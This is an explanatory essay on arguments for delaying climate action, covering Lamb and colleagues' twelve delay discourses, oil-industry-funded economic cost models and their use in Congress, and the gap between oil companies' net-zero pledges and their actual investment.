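In its 2014 report to shareholders, ExxonMobil accepted that fossil fuels were warming the planet but argued that strict limits on them would cost more than societies would bear. Arguments for delay like this are harder to answer than denial, because temperature measurements cannot settle who should pay for a carbon tax or whether Britain should act before China. People who make them are also often right about part of the problem.

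### Twelve arguments for waiting

The best-known list of these arguments comes from Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*. The ten researchers started with arguments they had met in their own work and refined the list using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media reports from Germany, Britain, Norway and the United States. They then grouped the arguments by what each one is used to deny: that acting is our responsibility, that transformative changes are necessary, that action is desirable given the costs, or that it is still possible.

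| Group | Argument | Example | What makes it persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Individualism | Yale University called consumption of fossil fuels, not production, the root of the problem | Consumers do burn most of the fuel |
| | Whataboutism | The politician Nigel Farage objected to closing British smelters when Britain emits 1.8% of the world's carbon dioxide | Most countries' shares really are small |
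| | Free rider excuse | The president of the Australian Young Liberals said other countries would simply emit more if Australia stopped | Countries do benefit from cuts that others pay for |
| Push non-transformative solutions | Technological optimism | A British minister said electric planes were "on the horizon" | Solar panels and batteries did improve quickly |
| | Fossil fuel solutionism | The head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, called the industry part of the solution | Gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal |
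| | All talk, little action | The British government answered a specific question about climate policy by praising its own record | Britain had cut its emissions substantially |
| | No sticks, just carrots | Germany's Free Democrats promoted efficiency but refused to prescribe behaviour by regulation | People prefer new choices to taxes and bans |
| Emphasise the downsides | Appeal to social justice | A British Treasury minister said an aviation tax would "hammer hard-working families" | Some green taxes do fall hardest on the poor |
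| | Appeal to well-being | A Massachusetts oil lobbyist warned of starvation if fossil fuel use ended tomorrow | Farms do run on diesel today |
| | Policy perfectionism | Germany's economy minister defended a low carbon price as a duty to "social peace" | Voters can reverse an unpopular policy |
| Surrender | Change is impossible | A *New York Times* writer called an end to carbon emissions within ten years "scarcely imaginable" | Energy systems have always changed slowly |
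| | Doomism | A *New Yorker* writer said we must admit that we cannot prevent a climate apocalypse | Some further warming is already unavoidable |

In *How 'discourses of delay' are used to slow climate action*, Lamb and colleagues (2020) say that all these arguments contain a grain of truth, and probably would not work without one. The oil lobbyist was right that people would starve if tractors ran out of fuel tomorrow, but no legislature was proposing that. The British minister's argument was weaker, because richer people fly much more. Lamb and colleagues call an aviation tax one of the most progressive green taxes on consumption, meaning it takes proportionally more from the rich.

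Doomism is easy to refute with numbers. If damage rises with the square of warming, limiting warming to 2.5°C instead of 3°C prevents 3² − 2.5² = 2.75 units of damage, while limiting it to 1°C instead of 1.5°C prevents only 1.5² − 1² = 1.25. On that assumption, avoiding half a degree of warming prevents more damage after the world has missed its targets than before.

Politicians and companies often combine these arguments. Supporters of British airport expansion point out that each airport accounts for only a few percent of flights and emissions, and add that clean aircraft are coming. But if every airport is allowed to expand because its share is small, total flying can grow without limit.

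Some of the examples are weak evidence of delay. The *New York Times* writer was discussing ending carbon emissions within five or ten years, which few energy researchers think is feasible. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that people may use these arguments in good faith. They did not measure how often people use the arguments or whether the arguments change minds.

### Other countries must act first

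In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution that Senator Chuck Hagel co-sponsored. It opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit rich countries' emissions without committing developing countries to limits in the same period.

American politicians still make the first objection, usually about China. In 2020, Representative Davis complained that world leaders and activists were letting China pollute more than the United States and the European Union combined. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, replied that the United States had caused 27% of all carbon emissions since 1850, twice as much as China and India together. China's annual emissions do exceed the American and European total, so most future cuts must happen outside the United States. But past emissions also count,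 and America's are the largest.

The argument can sound even stronger in smaller countries. Lamb quotes the nationalist Alternative for Germany, which told parliament that the planned German cuts would prevent at most 0.000653°C of warming. The IPCC estimates about 0.45°C of warming for every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the party's figure corresponds to about 1.5 billion tonnes, or roughly two years of German emissions. Thirty years of German emissions would cause about 0.01°C of warming. That is still small, but Germany emits around 2% of the world's carbon dioxide. Fifty emitters of that size would produce all of the world's emissions, and each could make the same argument.

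The free rider problem is a better reason to hesitate. Suppose ten identical countries could each adopt a policy that costs 100 and prevents damage of 180, spread evenly across all ten. Each country's gain would be:

One country acts alone: (180 ÷ 10) − 100 = −82

All ten act: 180 − 100 = +80

A government that refuses to go first under these conditions is reasoning correctly. But the same reasoning is the standard case for a treaty, and Hagel used it against one. His supporters could fairly object that Kyoto set no limits for China, whose emissions were growing quickly. The Paris Agreement answered much of this objection, because nearly every country set a target, including China and India. President Trump still announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, calling the agreement "less about the climate and more about other countries gaining a financial advantage". China's target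 did let its emissions keep rising until about 2030, and Trump offered to negotiate better terms. But he also objected to the cost of America's own target, which a stricter Chinese target would not have lowered.

### Judging who wants to delay

Anyone who uses the list of twelve delay arguments as a checklist will wrongly accuse some people of delay. A union official who warns about lost mining jobs may want Congress to add retraining to a climate bill, while a coal company may give the same warning to stop the bill. Pflieger and De Pryck made this criticism in 2023, arguing that intent and context decide whether a statement is a delay argument. Critics who ignore both can dismiss anyone who raises fairness or technology as an obstructionist.

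Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, largely accept the point. They reviewed earlier studies of climate arguments and found that few discussed intent explicitly. Researchers who did assess it, directly or indirectly, usually looked at a speaker's interests, behaviour and track record. They checked, for example, whether the speaker had taken money from a fossil fuel company, whether a politician who praised clean energy had voted against it, or whether an organisation had denied climate change before it began to worry about costs. Lamb and Mattila also suggest checking how many objections a speaker raises at once and whether the speaker is a professional communicator. They recommend stating the result as a degree of confidence, since nobody can observe a motive.

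As with the cigarette companies, conduct that contradicts a speaker's words is better evidence of insincerity than interest alone, since a coal miner has a large interest and is probably sincere. Track records are useful for judging organisations, but can be unfair to individuals who have changed their minds. Lamb and Mattila found only one study that followed people or organisations from denial to delay, so the common claim that the same people switched arguments has less support than its popularity suggests. ExxonMobil's advertorials are one of the better documented cases of this shift.

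Advocates of strong climate policy can also cause delay. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, gives three examples: insisting on transformational change and rejecting smaller steps, dismissing emissions targets as empty, and focusing on adaptation to a warmer climate. He found the first two in Lamb and colleagues' own paper. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, so a modest cut today can do more good than a large one later, and small steps sometimes lead to large ones, as rooftop solar panels have begun to do. Stern's criticism is more credible because he admired the paper and had worked with three of its authors. It exposes a weakness in the category of "non-transformative solutions", because calling some solutions a distraction requires already knowing which others will work.

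### From attacks on science to attacks on solutions

Researchers have used software to check whether opponents of climate policy moved from denial to delay. The largest early study, *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021), sorted claims into five categories: warming is not happening, people are not causing it, it is not bad, solutions will not work, and climate scientists or activists are unreliable. Trained readers labelled 87,178 paragraphs by hand. The researchers then trained a language model on these examples and used it to classify about 4.6 million paragraphs published between 1998 and 2020 by 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs.

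In the early years, the think tanks attacked solutions and scientists about equally. After 2008, they mainly attacked solutions. In the second quarter of 2009, as the House prepared to pass its cap-and-trade bill, more than 40% of the think tanks' claims were that climate policy is harmful. Attacks on clean energy reached their highest share in 2020, although the cost of renewable energy had fallen steeply. The blogs still mostly attacked science and scientists.

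The timing suggests that the think tanks were reacting to legislation more than to better science. Democrats had won Congress and Barack Obama was promising a climate law, so there was now a policy to oppose. An honest opponent of the law would also have shifted from arguing about science to arguing about policy at that point. Coan and colleagues concede that a few of their categories include mainstream views, such as the claim that carbon capture is unproven.

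They compared the claims of 14 think tanks with the share of each one's income that came from ten central conservative donors. Think tanks that depended more on these donors attacked science more and solutions less. The donors may have preferred the older argument against the science, or more respectable institutes may have had a wider choice of funders, but 14 organisations are too few to tell.

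Newer studies support the shift, although outright denial has survived in some places:

- Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, found that a growing proportion of speeches in Congress from 1994 to 2023 criticised the costs of solutions. Republicans were about 12 times as likely as Democrats to make contrarian claims.
- Meaghan Daly and two colleagues sampled posts on X by members of Congress in 2021. In Colorado Arts and Sciences Magazine's *Politicians talk climate change on X* (2026), Daly says that very few questioned the science, while many emphasised costs or asked why America should act if others would not.
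- Locatelli, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South*, classified 226,775 Brazilian YouTube videos. Outright denial fell from 753 videos in 2019 to 426 in 2024, while "new denial" rose from 546 to 709.

The Brazilian numbers should be read with some caution because Locatelli and colleagues' software correctly separated old from new denial in only 77% of test cases. Their definition of new denial also includes personal attacks, such as videos calling the activist Greta Thunberg a fraud, which are not arguments about policy. Such attacks are common elsewhere too. *Augmented CARDS* (2024) applied the 2021 study's categories to five million tweets from 2022, and over half of the contrarian claims were attacks on people in the climate movement, according to Skeptical Science's *New paper about detecting climate misinformation on Twitter/X*.

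The oil industry was using arguments about both cost and science by 1991. These studies can give the impression that the cost arguments came later, because they measure how the mix of arguments changed.

### The economists the oil industry hired

*Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) traces the cost argument through the work of Charles River Associates, an American consulting firm, and its economist David Montgomery. Before the industry took up the argument, the economists Thomas Schelling and William Nordhaus had suggested in a 1983 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that adapting to warming might be cheaper than preventing it, though neither gave a detailed analysis. The American Petroleum Institute (API) paid for a 1991 study in which Montgomery estimated that cutting American emissions by 20% would require a carbon tax of $200 a ton and reduce national output by 1.7% in 2020.

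For its campaign against the Kyoto Protocol, the API hired Montgomery again, with Paul Bernstein (not Lenny Bernstein of Mobil) and Thomas Rutherford. The details of their model remain private, but Franta reconstructs the method from their published reports:

1. They forecast emissions without any policy. Those of the rich countries would grow by about 60% by 2030.
2. They subtracted the emissions that a treaty would allow, either 1990 levels from 2010 onwards or 10% less.
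3. They assumed that people would close most of this gap by using less energy, and not by switching to cleaner sources.
4. They calculated how much energy prices would have to rise to make people use that much less. Their estimate depended on how easily businesses could replace energy with labour or machinery.
5. They converted the price rise into a carbon price, lost output and lost jobs.

The model put the carbon price at $200 to $350 a ton in 2010 and $430 to $580 in 2030. It included a clean source of energy, but at six times the price of fossil fuel, or four times in the optimistic case, and that price never fell. The price was reasonable for solar power in 1997, but it was a very poor forecast, because by the early 2020s new wind and solar plants produced electricity more cheaply than new coal plants in much of the world.

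The economists also assumed that the economy was already running as well as it could, so in their model any limit on emissions had to make it poorer. Bernstein told Franta that he thinks the API knew such a model would show a cost. Florentin Krause, a critic at the time, complained that the model left out the methods companies would invent once they had to pay for emissions. Most importantly, the model put no value on cleaner air or on the damage that lower emissions would prevent.

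### How the estimates reached Congress

Opponents cited the firm's figures, or those of its former economists, against one policy after another:

| Year | Policy | Figure that opponents cited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Energy tax | Almost 400,000 jobs lost by 1998 | Died in the Senate |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | Growth lower by 1% a year, rising to 3% | United States never ratified it |
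| 2003 | McCain–Lieberman cap-and-trade bill | Up to 610,000 jobs lost by 2020 | Defeated, 55 to 43 |
| 2005 | Second version of that bill | 1.3 million jobs lost in 2020 | Defeated, 60 to 38 |
| 2009 | House cap-and-trade bill | 2.3 to 2.7 million fewer jobs each year to 2030 | Never reached a vote in the Senate |
| 2017 | Paris Agreement | 6.5 million jobs lost by 2040 | Trump announced withdrawal |

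Few of these numbers came with a comparison. The American economy added about 15 million jobs between 1993 and 1998. Even if Montgomery's forecast for the energy tax had been right, the economy would still have added more than 14 million.

The figures also changed as people repeated them. In a 1992 letter to the *New York Times*, William O'Keefe of the API warned that merely stabilising emissions would reduce output by 2% in the late 1990s. The loss Montgomery had predicted was slightly smaller, resulted from a much larger cut, and came more than twenty years later. Hagel told the Senate in 1997 that limits would reduce economic growth by 1% a year, rising to 3%. Mobil's advertorial on the same study gave losses of $105 billion in 2010 and $460 billion in 2030, roughly 1% and 3% of the output expected in those years. Hagel seems to have mistaken losses in output for cuts in the annual growth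 rate. If growth fell from 2.5% to 1.5% a year, the economy after twenty years would be about 18% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

Audiences rarely learned who had paid for the research. The 1991 report named the API as its sponsor, but O'Keefe's letter described Charles River Associates only as "an economics research organization". In 1997 Mobil recommended two "credible" studies to *Times* readers without mentioning that the API, to which Mobil belonged, had funded both. In 2009 Representative Virginia Foxx called the firm "independent". Senator James Inhofe said in 2013 that, to his knowledge, nobody had challenged the firm, though Krause had done so in 1997 and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had commissioned a critique in 2005.

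Franta thinks the studies were key to defeating these policies. He shows convincingly that opponents relied on them, but many senators from coal and oil states would have voted no without them. In *Defeating cap-and-trade*, Nanko and Coan (2024) found that contrarian witnesses had wide access to hearings on such bills and that contrarian testimony rose with fossil fuel lobbying, but this is also only a correlation. Franta documents that the API paid for most of the studies in the 1990s and for one in 2007, but he does not name who sponsored the studies that opponents cited against the 2003, 2005 and 2009 bills. He again discloses that he has worked as a consulting expert in climate lawsuits.

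The economists may well have believed their results. Bernstein still considers the cost estimates sound and notes that university groups, including one at MIT with fossil fuel sponsors, produced similar ones. The Clinton administration's estimate for Kyoto was ten times lower, but it depended on the optimistic assumption that American companies could buy cheap emissions cuts abroad. Bernstein regrets that "our analysis just talked about the costs". He thinks it was proper to use the models to compare two ways of reaching the same target, but that the industry misused them to argue for doing nothing.

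### What a cost figure leaves out

Suppose a climate policy costs 100 and prevents damage of 180.

**Illustration 1: counting only costs**

Costs only: −100

Costs and benefits: 180 − 100 = +80

This policy would fail in a model that omits benefits, and so would one that prevented damage of 18,000. Nobody can use such a model to judge whether a policy is worthwhile.

Counting the benefits does not end the argument, however, because people pay the costs first. Economists usually discount future benefits, meaning that they count them for less the later they arrive, partly because people in the future will probably be richer. If the damage of 180 would occur in thirty years, its value today is:

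At 1% a year: 180 ÷ 1.01³⁰ = 134

At 2% a year: 180 ÷ 1.02³⁰ = 99

At 5% a year: 180 ÷ 1.05³⁰ = 42

The policy is clearly worth its cost at a discount rate of 1%, almost breaks even at 2% and is a bad investment at 5%. Two honest economists can therefore agree on all the physical facts and still disagree about the policy, but they would have to defend their discount rates openly.

Large losses can also look worse than they are if nobody mentions growth. If a policy cuts an economy's annual output from 100 to 98 and growth continues at 2.5% a year, output passes 100 again within a year.

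**Illustration 2: recovering a 2% loss**

After one year: 98 × 1.025 = 100.45

Time needed to return to 100: ln(100 ÷ 98) ÷ ln(1.025) = 0.82 years, or about ten months

In 1991, Montgomery estimated a loss of 1.7% by 2020. At this growth rate, Americans would have had to wait about eight months longer for the income they would otherwise have had at the start of 2020. O'Keefe called a loss of similar size a "drastic impact" on jobs and living standards.

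A 2% loss is still a lot of money. If a $30 trillion economy, about the size of America's, stays 2% smaller than it would otherwise have been, it loses $600 billion every year. The 2% is also an average, and some places lose more. A coal town that loses its mine does not recover in ten months, even if software companies elsewhere are growing.

### When the objections are sound

When Daly and her colleagues coded the politicians' posts, they had to separate fair objections from delay. According to Colorado Arts and Sciences Magazine, they classified a post about the downsides of climate action as delay if it did not also acknowledge how serious climate change is. They did not count calls for retraining fossil fuel workers as delay. Their rule is sensible but easy to satisfy, since a politician can call climate change serious and still oppose every measure against it. A short post may also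 leave out the danger because its author is discussing something else. Asking what the speaker would support instead reveals more.

An objection to a climate policy's cost is sound when the speaker weighs that cost against the damage avoided, or can name a cheaper way to achieve the same cut in emissions. If one programme removes a million tonnes of carbon dioxide for $50 million and another does it for $200 million, a person who opposes the second may care about the climate as much as its supporters do.

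Fairness objections are often right about a climate policy as first proposed. Suppose a government taxes carbon dioxide at $50 a tonne. A poor household that emits 10 tonnes pays $500, or 2.5% of its $20,000 income. A rich household that emits 30 tonnes pays $1,500, or 1% of its $150,000 income. But if the government splits the revenue equally between them, each household receives $1,000, so the poor one gains $500 and the rich one loses $500. A critic who mentions only the tax leaves out this rebate. Rebates still do little for a miner who loses his job or a rural worker who has to drive long distances, and they have not made carbon pricing reliably popular. France suspended a planned fuel tax increase in 2018 after weeks of protests by the *gilets jaunes*, many of them from places with few alternatives to driving.

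Competitiveness matters most for industries that use a lot of energy and sell in world markets, such as steel, aluminium and some chemicals. If a carbon price closes a British smelter and its customers buy from a dirtier one abroad, Britain loses the jobs and world emissions may rise. Farage's argument about the smelters was therefore stronger than his argument about Britain's 1.8%. A government can reduce the problem by charging importers for the carbon dioxide that foreign factories emit in making their goods, and anyone concerned only about unfair competition should welcome such a charge. The objection is much weaker for businesses such as hairdressers, which don't compete with businesses abroad.

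The API commissioned studies that criticized both carbon pricing and the alternatives to it. In 2007, after years of using Charles River Associates to show that carbon taxes and cap and trade were too expensive, it hired the firm to study fuel economy standards and requirements for renewable energy. The economists concluded that these were even worse. Many independent economists agree that a carbon price is cheaper than such rules, and someone who wanted to cut emissions at the lowest cost would have taken the result as a reason to support one. Opponents in Congress cited the study against the rules, and when the next cap-and-trade bill reached the House in 2009, they cited the firm's figures against that too.

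## Promises of a responsible transition compared with investment

In January 2009 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, endorsed a carbon tax. Five months later the House passed the cap-and-trade bill, which his company opposed. Over the next decade the large oil companies endorsed the Paris Agreement, and most later promised some version of "net zero" emissions by 2050. Such statements are transition messaging, which presents the company as leading a gradual, responsible move to cleaner energy. Nobody could prove in 2020 that a promise for 2050 was false, but the spending on oil and gas that companies report every year offers some evidence, because a company that expects to sell less oil has little reason to look for more.

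### The parts of a transition promise

Much of the evidence about what the companies privately thought of their promises comes from *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (2024), a report by House Oversight Committee Democrats and the Senate Budget Committee. The House committee subpoenaed ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP, the API and the US Chamber of Commerce in 2021. Democratic staff chose which documents to quote, and by their count the companies withheld or heavily redacted more than 4,000 others, so the public has not seen a fair sample.

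A company usually starts by accepting the goal. ExxonMobil, BP and Shell declared their support for the Paris Agreement in 2015, and Chevron followed in 2016. Their support committed them to little, because the agreement places no obligations on companies. BP's head of climate policy argued in 2017 that the United States should stay in it, since "No one is committed to anything, other than to stay in the game."

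Another tactic is to set a distant target. In 2021 Shell promised to cut its carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of energy sold, by 20% by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 100% by 2050. More than half of the cut would come after 2035, when few of the executives who promised it will still work there.

The company then offers a solution that suits its present business, as ExxonMobil did in its "Fossil Fuel Savior" advertorials. Gas often comes from the same wells as oil, carbon capture lets a power station keep burning fossil fuel, and motorists could buy algae fuel at an ordinary petrol station. An offset, which is a payment to someone else to cut emissions or plant trees, requires no change to the business. It is also hard to verify, because the trees might have been there without the payment. According to research cited by the congressional staff, most of Chevron's offsets were worthless.

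Once a company has accepted the goal and offered a solution, it can call binding limits premature. In 2019 BP opposed a shareholder resolution that demanded emissions targets for its products. It said it had "no control over these emissions" and needed flexibility because the pace of the transition was uncertain. In February 2020 it did set targets for its products, but on terms it could change at any time. The API's voluntary methane programme had a similar purpose. According to a 2017 API document, it would help to "stave off future regulation".

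### What a net-zero pledge can leave out

A company reaches net zero when it removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits, or pays others to do so. The value of a net-zero pledge depends on which emissions the company counts. ExxonMobil's 2022 pledge covers only emissions from the sites it operates. It leaves out emissions from customers burning its fuel, which make up around 85% of the company's total.

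Suppose a company with these proportions keeps its promise and also sells 20% more fuel:

| | Today | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own operations | 15 | 0 |
| Customers burning the fuel | 85 | 102 |
| Total | 100 | 102 |

The company can now advertise net-zero operations, although the emissions connected with its business have risen. The growth in sales that cancels the whole benefit is:

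15 ÷ 85 = 18%

For Chevron, whose operations account for less than 10% of its emissions, output growth of about 11% would be enough to offset the elimination of its operational emissions. In December 2023, ExxonMobil forecast that its output would rise from 3.8 to 4.2 million barrels a day by 2027. On the proportions above, that would add about 9 units of emissions in four years, more than half of what its pledge would remove by 2050.

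Shell's pledge does include its customers, but the targets for 2030 and 2035 are for intensity, which a company can lower without selling any less oil. If it sells 100 units of energy from oil, with emissions of 100, and then adds 25 units of wind power, its intensity becomes:

100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.8

This meets a 20% target with the same emissions as before. A company can also sell an oil field to a competitor, which removes the emissions from its own total without closing any wells. In 2021 Shell promised to reduce its oil production by 1–2% a year, and it counted such sales towards the reduction.

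ExxonMobil has argued that figures for customers' emissions can be misleading. If a power station switches from coal to ExxonMobil's gas, global emissions fall but the company's reported total rises. The example is sound and would justify publishing an estimate of the coal displaced alongside the total. It does little to justify omitting the total, because most of the oil ExxonMobil sells does not replace coal.

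### Gas, carbon capture and algae

Oil companies describe natural gas as a "bridge fuel", which replaces coal until renewable energy can take over. Gas is mostly methane. Burning a tonne of methane produces 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a coal plant emits about twice as much for the same electricity, so gas saves roughly 2.75 tonnes. But methane that leaks before anyone burns it warms the planet about 84 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over twenty years, and about 30 times as much over a century. The leak that would cancel the saving, as a share of the gas burned, is:

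Over 20 years: 2.75 ÷ 84 = 3.3%

Over 100 years: 2.75 ÷ 30 = 9.2%

Coal mines leak methane too, which raises both thresholds somewhat. Aerial surveys of American oil and gas regions have found leaks ranging from under 1% to more than 9%, so gas is clearly better for the climate than coal if it comes from a well-run field but may be worse if the field is badly run. The congressional staff go too far when they write that the industry knew gas was no cleaner than other fossil fuels without carbon capture.

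The companies' documents are more convincing on how long gas was meant to serve as a bridge fuel. In 2017 someone at BP commented that a draft speech for the chief executive, Robert Dudley, ignored the concern that gas plants, once built, lock in too many emissions for the 2°C limit unless they capture their carbon. In 2018 BP planned a campaign, costing $1.1 million in its first year, to present gas as "the perfect partner" for renewables. A 2021 planning document gave the aim as "an enduring role over the next decades".

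Carbon capture means trapping carbon dioxide at a chimney and storing it underground. Cement works and some other factories may have few other ways to cut their emissions. BP's staff acknowledged in 2016 that commercial use was "very limited" and that the technology needed a "robust carbon price" to spread. They also expected it to prolong demand for gas. A 2018 briefing estimated that it would allow another 59 years of gas use and 29 years of oil use at current rates of consumption. ExxonMobil estimated that the world would have to deploy the technology at 185 times the current rate to reach net zero by 2050. Its publicity staff nevertheless proposed in 2019 a series of advertisements featuring children that would play down the idea that carbon capture is hard.

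The staff are only partly fair in blaming the companies for not paying for carbon capture out of their record profits, because a power station that captures its carbon has higher costs and nothing extra to sell. ExxonMobil's current chief executive, Darren Woods, made this point in February 2024 when he said customers would not pay for carbon capture. The obvious remedy is a carbon price high enough to make capture cheaper than polluting, and a company that was counting on capture would have a strong reason to campaign for one.

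Algae fuel is the clearest case of companies advertising a technology long before it was ready. Between 2009 and 2023 ExxonMobil spent about $350 million on algae research and nearly $175 million on advertising it, according to public information. Its staff wrote in 2018 that the fuel was decades away from the necessary scale, and an internal paper put the cost of developing and deploying it at billions of dollars. When an employee worried that the pictures in an advertisement suggested the work was already expanding, a colleague replied that the pictures had "tested very well". ExxonMobil ended the programme in 2023, after BP, Shell and Chevron had dropped theirs. Research often fails, and $350 million is a serious attempt, but readers of the advertisements could not have guessed that the fuel was decades away.

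### What four companies said, planned and spent

Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, compared the four companies' words with their conduct from 2009 to 2020. They did this in three steps:

1. They counted 39 keywords, such as "climate", "transition" and "renewable", in each annual report and divided by the report's length.
2. They scored each company every year on 25 indicators, of which 14 were pledges or disclosures and 11 were actions. A company received +1 for a step towards clean energy, −1 for a step that contradicted it and 0 if its reports contained no evidence either way.
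3. They collected figures on capital spending, earnings, production, reserves and sales, with outside data on renewable energy.

The European companies increased their use of climate and low-carbon energy terms the most. Shell used "low-carbon energy" 59 times in its 2009 report and 503 times in 2020, and BP's use of terms about climate change rose from 22 to 326. Chevron mentioned "climate" only 45 times over all twelve years. ExxonMobil's counts are less reliable because it published short summaries until 2020.

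All four companies made more pledges over time, but in most years they scored considerably lower for actions than for pledges. BP did best and was the only one with a step-by-step plan for changing its business. ExxonMobil and Chevron never scored above zero for actions. This comparison is generous to the companies because five of the 11 "actions" are written plans, one is joining an industry climate group and one is publishing a figure. Only four concern what a company produces, explores for or considers when it invests.

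The companies' investments changed less than their promises. From 2010 to the third quarter of 2018, BP put a little over 2% of its capital spending into clean energy, Shell 1.33%, and the two American companies just over 0.2% each. BP had the most renewable capacity, equal to about two large gas-fired power stations. Shell promised to invest $1–2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020, but disclosed a figure only for 2020, $0.9 billion. In the year BP announced that it would shift investment away from oil and gas, it acquired 58,000 square kilometres of new exploration rights. Li and her colleagues concluded that accusations of greenwashing, or exaggerating one's environmental record, were well founded.

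ExxonMobil, which made the weakest promises, was the only one of the four whose production fell steadily, by about 17% between 2011 and 2020. The researchers attribute the fall to the market, so output alone is poor evidence of what a company intends. The spending data end before BP and Shell made their net-zero pledges, so they provide only a baseline for judging whether the pledges changed anything.

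The think tank InfluenceMap's more recent *Big Oil’s ‘Low Carbon’ Investments and Lobbying Do Not Match its ‘Green’* (2022) covers the same four companies and TotalEnergies. In 2021, 60% of their public messages contained green claims and 23% promoted oil and gas, while 12% of their 2022 capital spending was forecast to go to low-carbon activities. The sample contained 3,421 items, according to edie's *report warns of systematic misalignment between oil giants green advertising and spending*. InfluenceMap also estimated that the companies spent $750 million a year on climate messages, but it based this on the number of communications staff they employed.

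A topic's share of a company's messages and its share of the company's spending measure different things, so they need not match. A supermarket may fill half its December advertisements with turkeys even if they make up only 2% of its sales. But comparing the two shares does show that someone who knew these companies only from their messages would badly misjudge their business.

The companies' low-carbon spending did grow. An earlier edition, InfluenceMap's *Big Oil's Real Agenda on Climate Change*, forecast a share of 3% for 2019. Some of the rise may reflect looser definitions, since Shell and TotalEnergies both counted some gas investments as low-carbon.

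For 2023, the House Oversight Committee Democrats and Senate Budget Committee give shares of 4% for Chevron, 6% for ExxonMobil and 11% for Shell. These shares are too low because the total includes dividends and share buybacks. ExxonMobil's $3.5 billion was about 13% of its capital spending alone. The figures also come from an article published in August 2023, so they cannot be full-year results. By any of these measures, the companies put most of their investment into fossil fuels.

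### The carbon tax as a "talking point"

On 30 June 2021, Britain's Channel 4 News broadcast a secret recording of Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist since 2014, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2021). Reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's journalism unit, had posed as headhunters and interviewed him for a job. CBS News' *Exxon faces heat after lobbyists' comments on climate change cause furor* quotes McCoy as saying that a carbon tax was "not going to happen" because nobody would propose taxing all Americans. He said that supporting one "gives us a talking point" when people ask what ExxonMobil is for. He also said that the company had fought some of the science and joined "shadow groups", though he denied that it had hidden its own research.

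Woods apologised the same day. He said that the comments did not represent ExxonMobil's position and that McCoy and a second lobbyist on the tapes "were never involved in developing the company's policy positions". McCoy also apologised, and said some of his remarks had been taken out of context. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) asked Greenpeace for the unedited video. On 2 July Woods issued another statement, saying ExxonMobil still backed a carbon tax but was also discussing other options, such as rules for particular sectors (Axios' *Exxon boss tries to make amends for covert lobbyist tapes* (2021)).

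McCoy thought he was being considered for a job, so he had good reason to try to sound shrewd. He was also predicting that a carbon tax would fail, and a company can sincerely support a tax it doesn't expect to pass. But lobbyists know what their employer asks Congress for, even if they don't write the policy. The company's spending also fits his account fairly well. OE Digital's *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy* reported that the company had promoted its gift of $1 million over two years to a campaign for a carbon tax, when its lobbying budget was $12 million a year.

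An internal BP message from Trump's first term is better evidence than the tape, because its writer was not trying to impress anyone. The writer reasoned that a carbon tax could spare BP from a future rule on refinery emissions. Because Trump's administration would never issue that rule, a carbon tax was less useful to BP for the moment. A company that reasons this way supports a carbon tax most when it fears stricter regulation.

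### The retreat from pledges, 2023 to 2026

In 2020 BP planned to produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than it had in 2019, a cut no other large oil company had proposed. In February 2023 it lowered the planned cut to 25%, and in February 2025 it abandoned the plan. Under its new strategy, BP would produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, compared with 2.6 million in 2019 and about 1.5 million under the original plan. It raised its oil and gas investment to around $10 billion a year and cut planned spending on low-carbon businesses by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 and $2 billion. The chief executive, Murray Auchincloss, said BP had gone "too far, too fast". In January 2026 the company warned of write-downs of $4 to $5 billion, mainly on its low-carbon businesses.

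In June 2023, Shell dropped its plan to reduce oil production and said it would keep output stable. In March 2024, it weakened its 2030 carbon intensity target to a cut of 15–20% and dropped its 2035 target. It kept its target of net zero by 2050 but described it as "currently outside our planning period". That wording is partly legal caution, since Shell's detailed plans cover only about ten years, but it also means that no current plan leads to the target. ExxonMobil, which had promised less, cut its planned low-carbon spending to 2030 from about $30 billion to $20 billion in December 2025.

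The companies also changed their language. In 2020 they promoted algae, captured carbon and green hydrogen, but within a few years they were saying that fossil fuels are here to stay (Truthdig's *Big Oil Has Moved on From ‘Greenwashing.’ Here’s the New Playbook*). The campaign group Clean Creatives reviewed 1,859 messages that BP, ExxonMobil, Shell and Chevron published between 2020 and 2024. It found that all four changed their messaging in very similar ways, notably after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to The Nation (2026). Clean Creatives is not neutral, since it urges advertising agencies to drop fossil fuel clients, but the companies' own speeches clearly show the change. Energy security, meaning a reliable supply that no hostile government can cut off, became a common argument for producing more oil and gas.

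People who use the newer phrase "energy addition" argue that new energy sources have always added to the old ones without replacing them, and that wind and solar power are doing the same. This is largely right about the past. The world burns more coal today than it did before the age of oil, and coal use reached a record in 2024. But a carbon budget requires fossil fuel use to fall, so anyone who presents "energy addition" as a forecast is predicting that governments will miss their climate targets. Lamb and colleagues would probably classify this argument as "change is impossible".

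The newer language is more honest in one respect. Since 2023, these companies have narrowed the gap between their green claims and their spending mostly by changing the claims. When BP says it will sell more oil, investors now get an accurate idea of its plans.

### Whether demand, returns and policy explain it

The companies explain the retreat by saying that they don't set the pace of the transition. They say they will sell oil as long as people want it, invest where shareholders earn the best return, and move faster when governments make it worthwhile.

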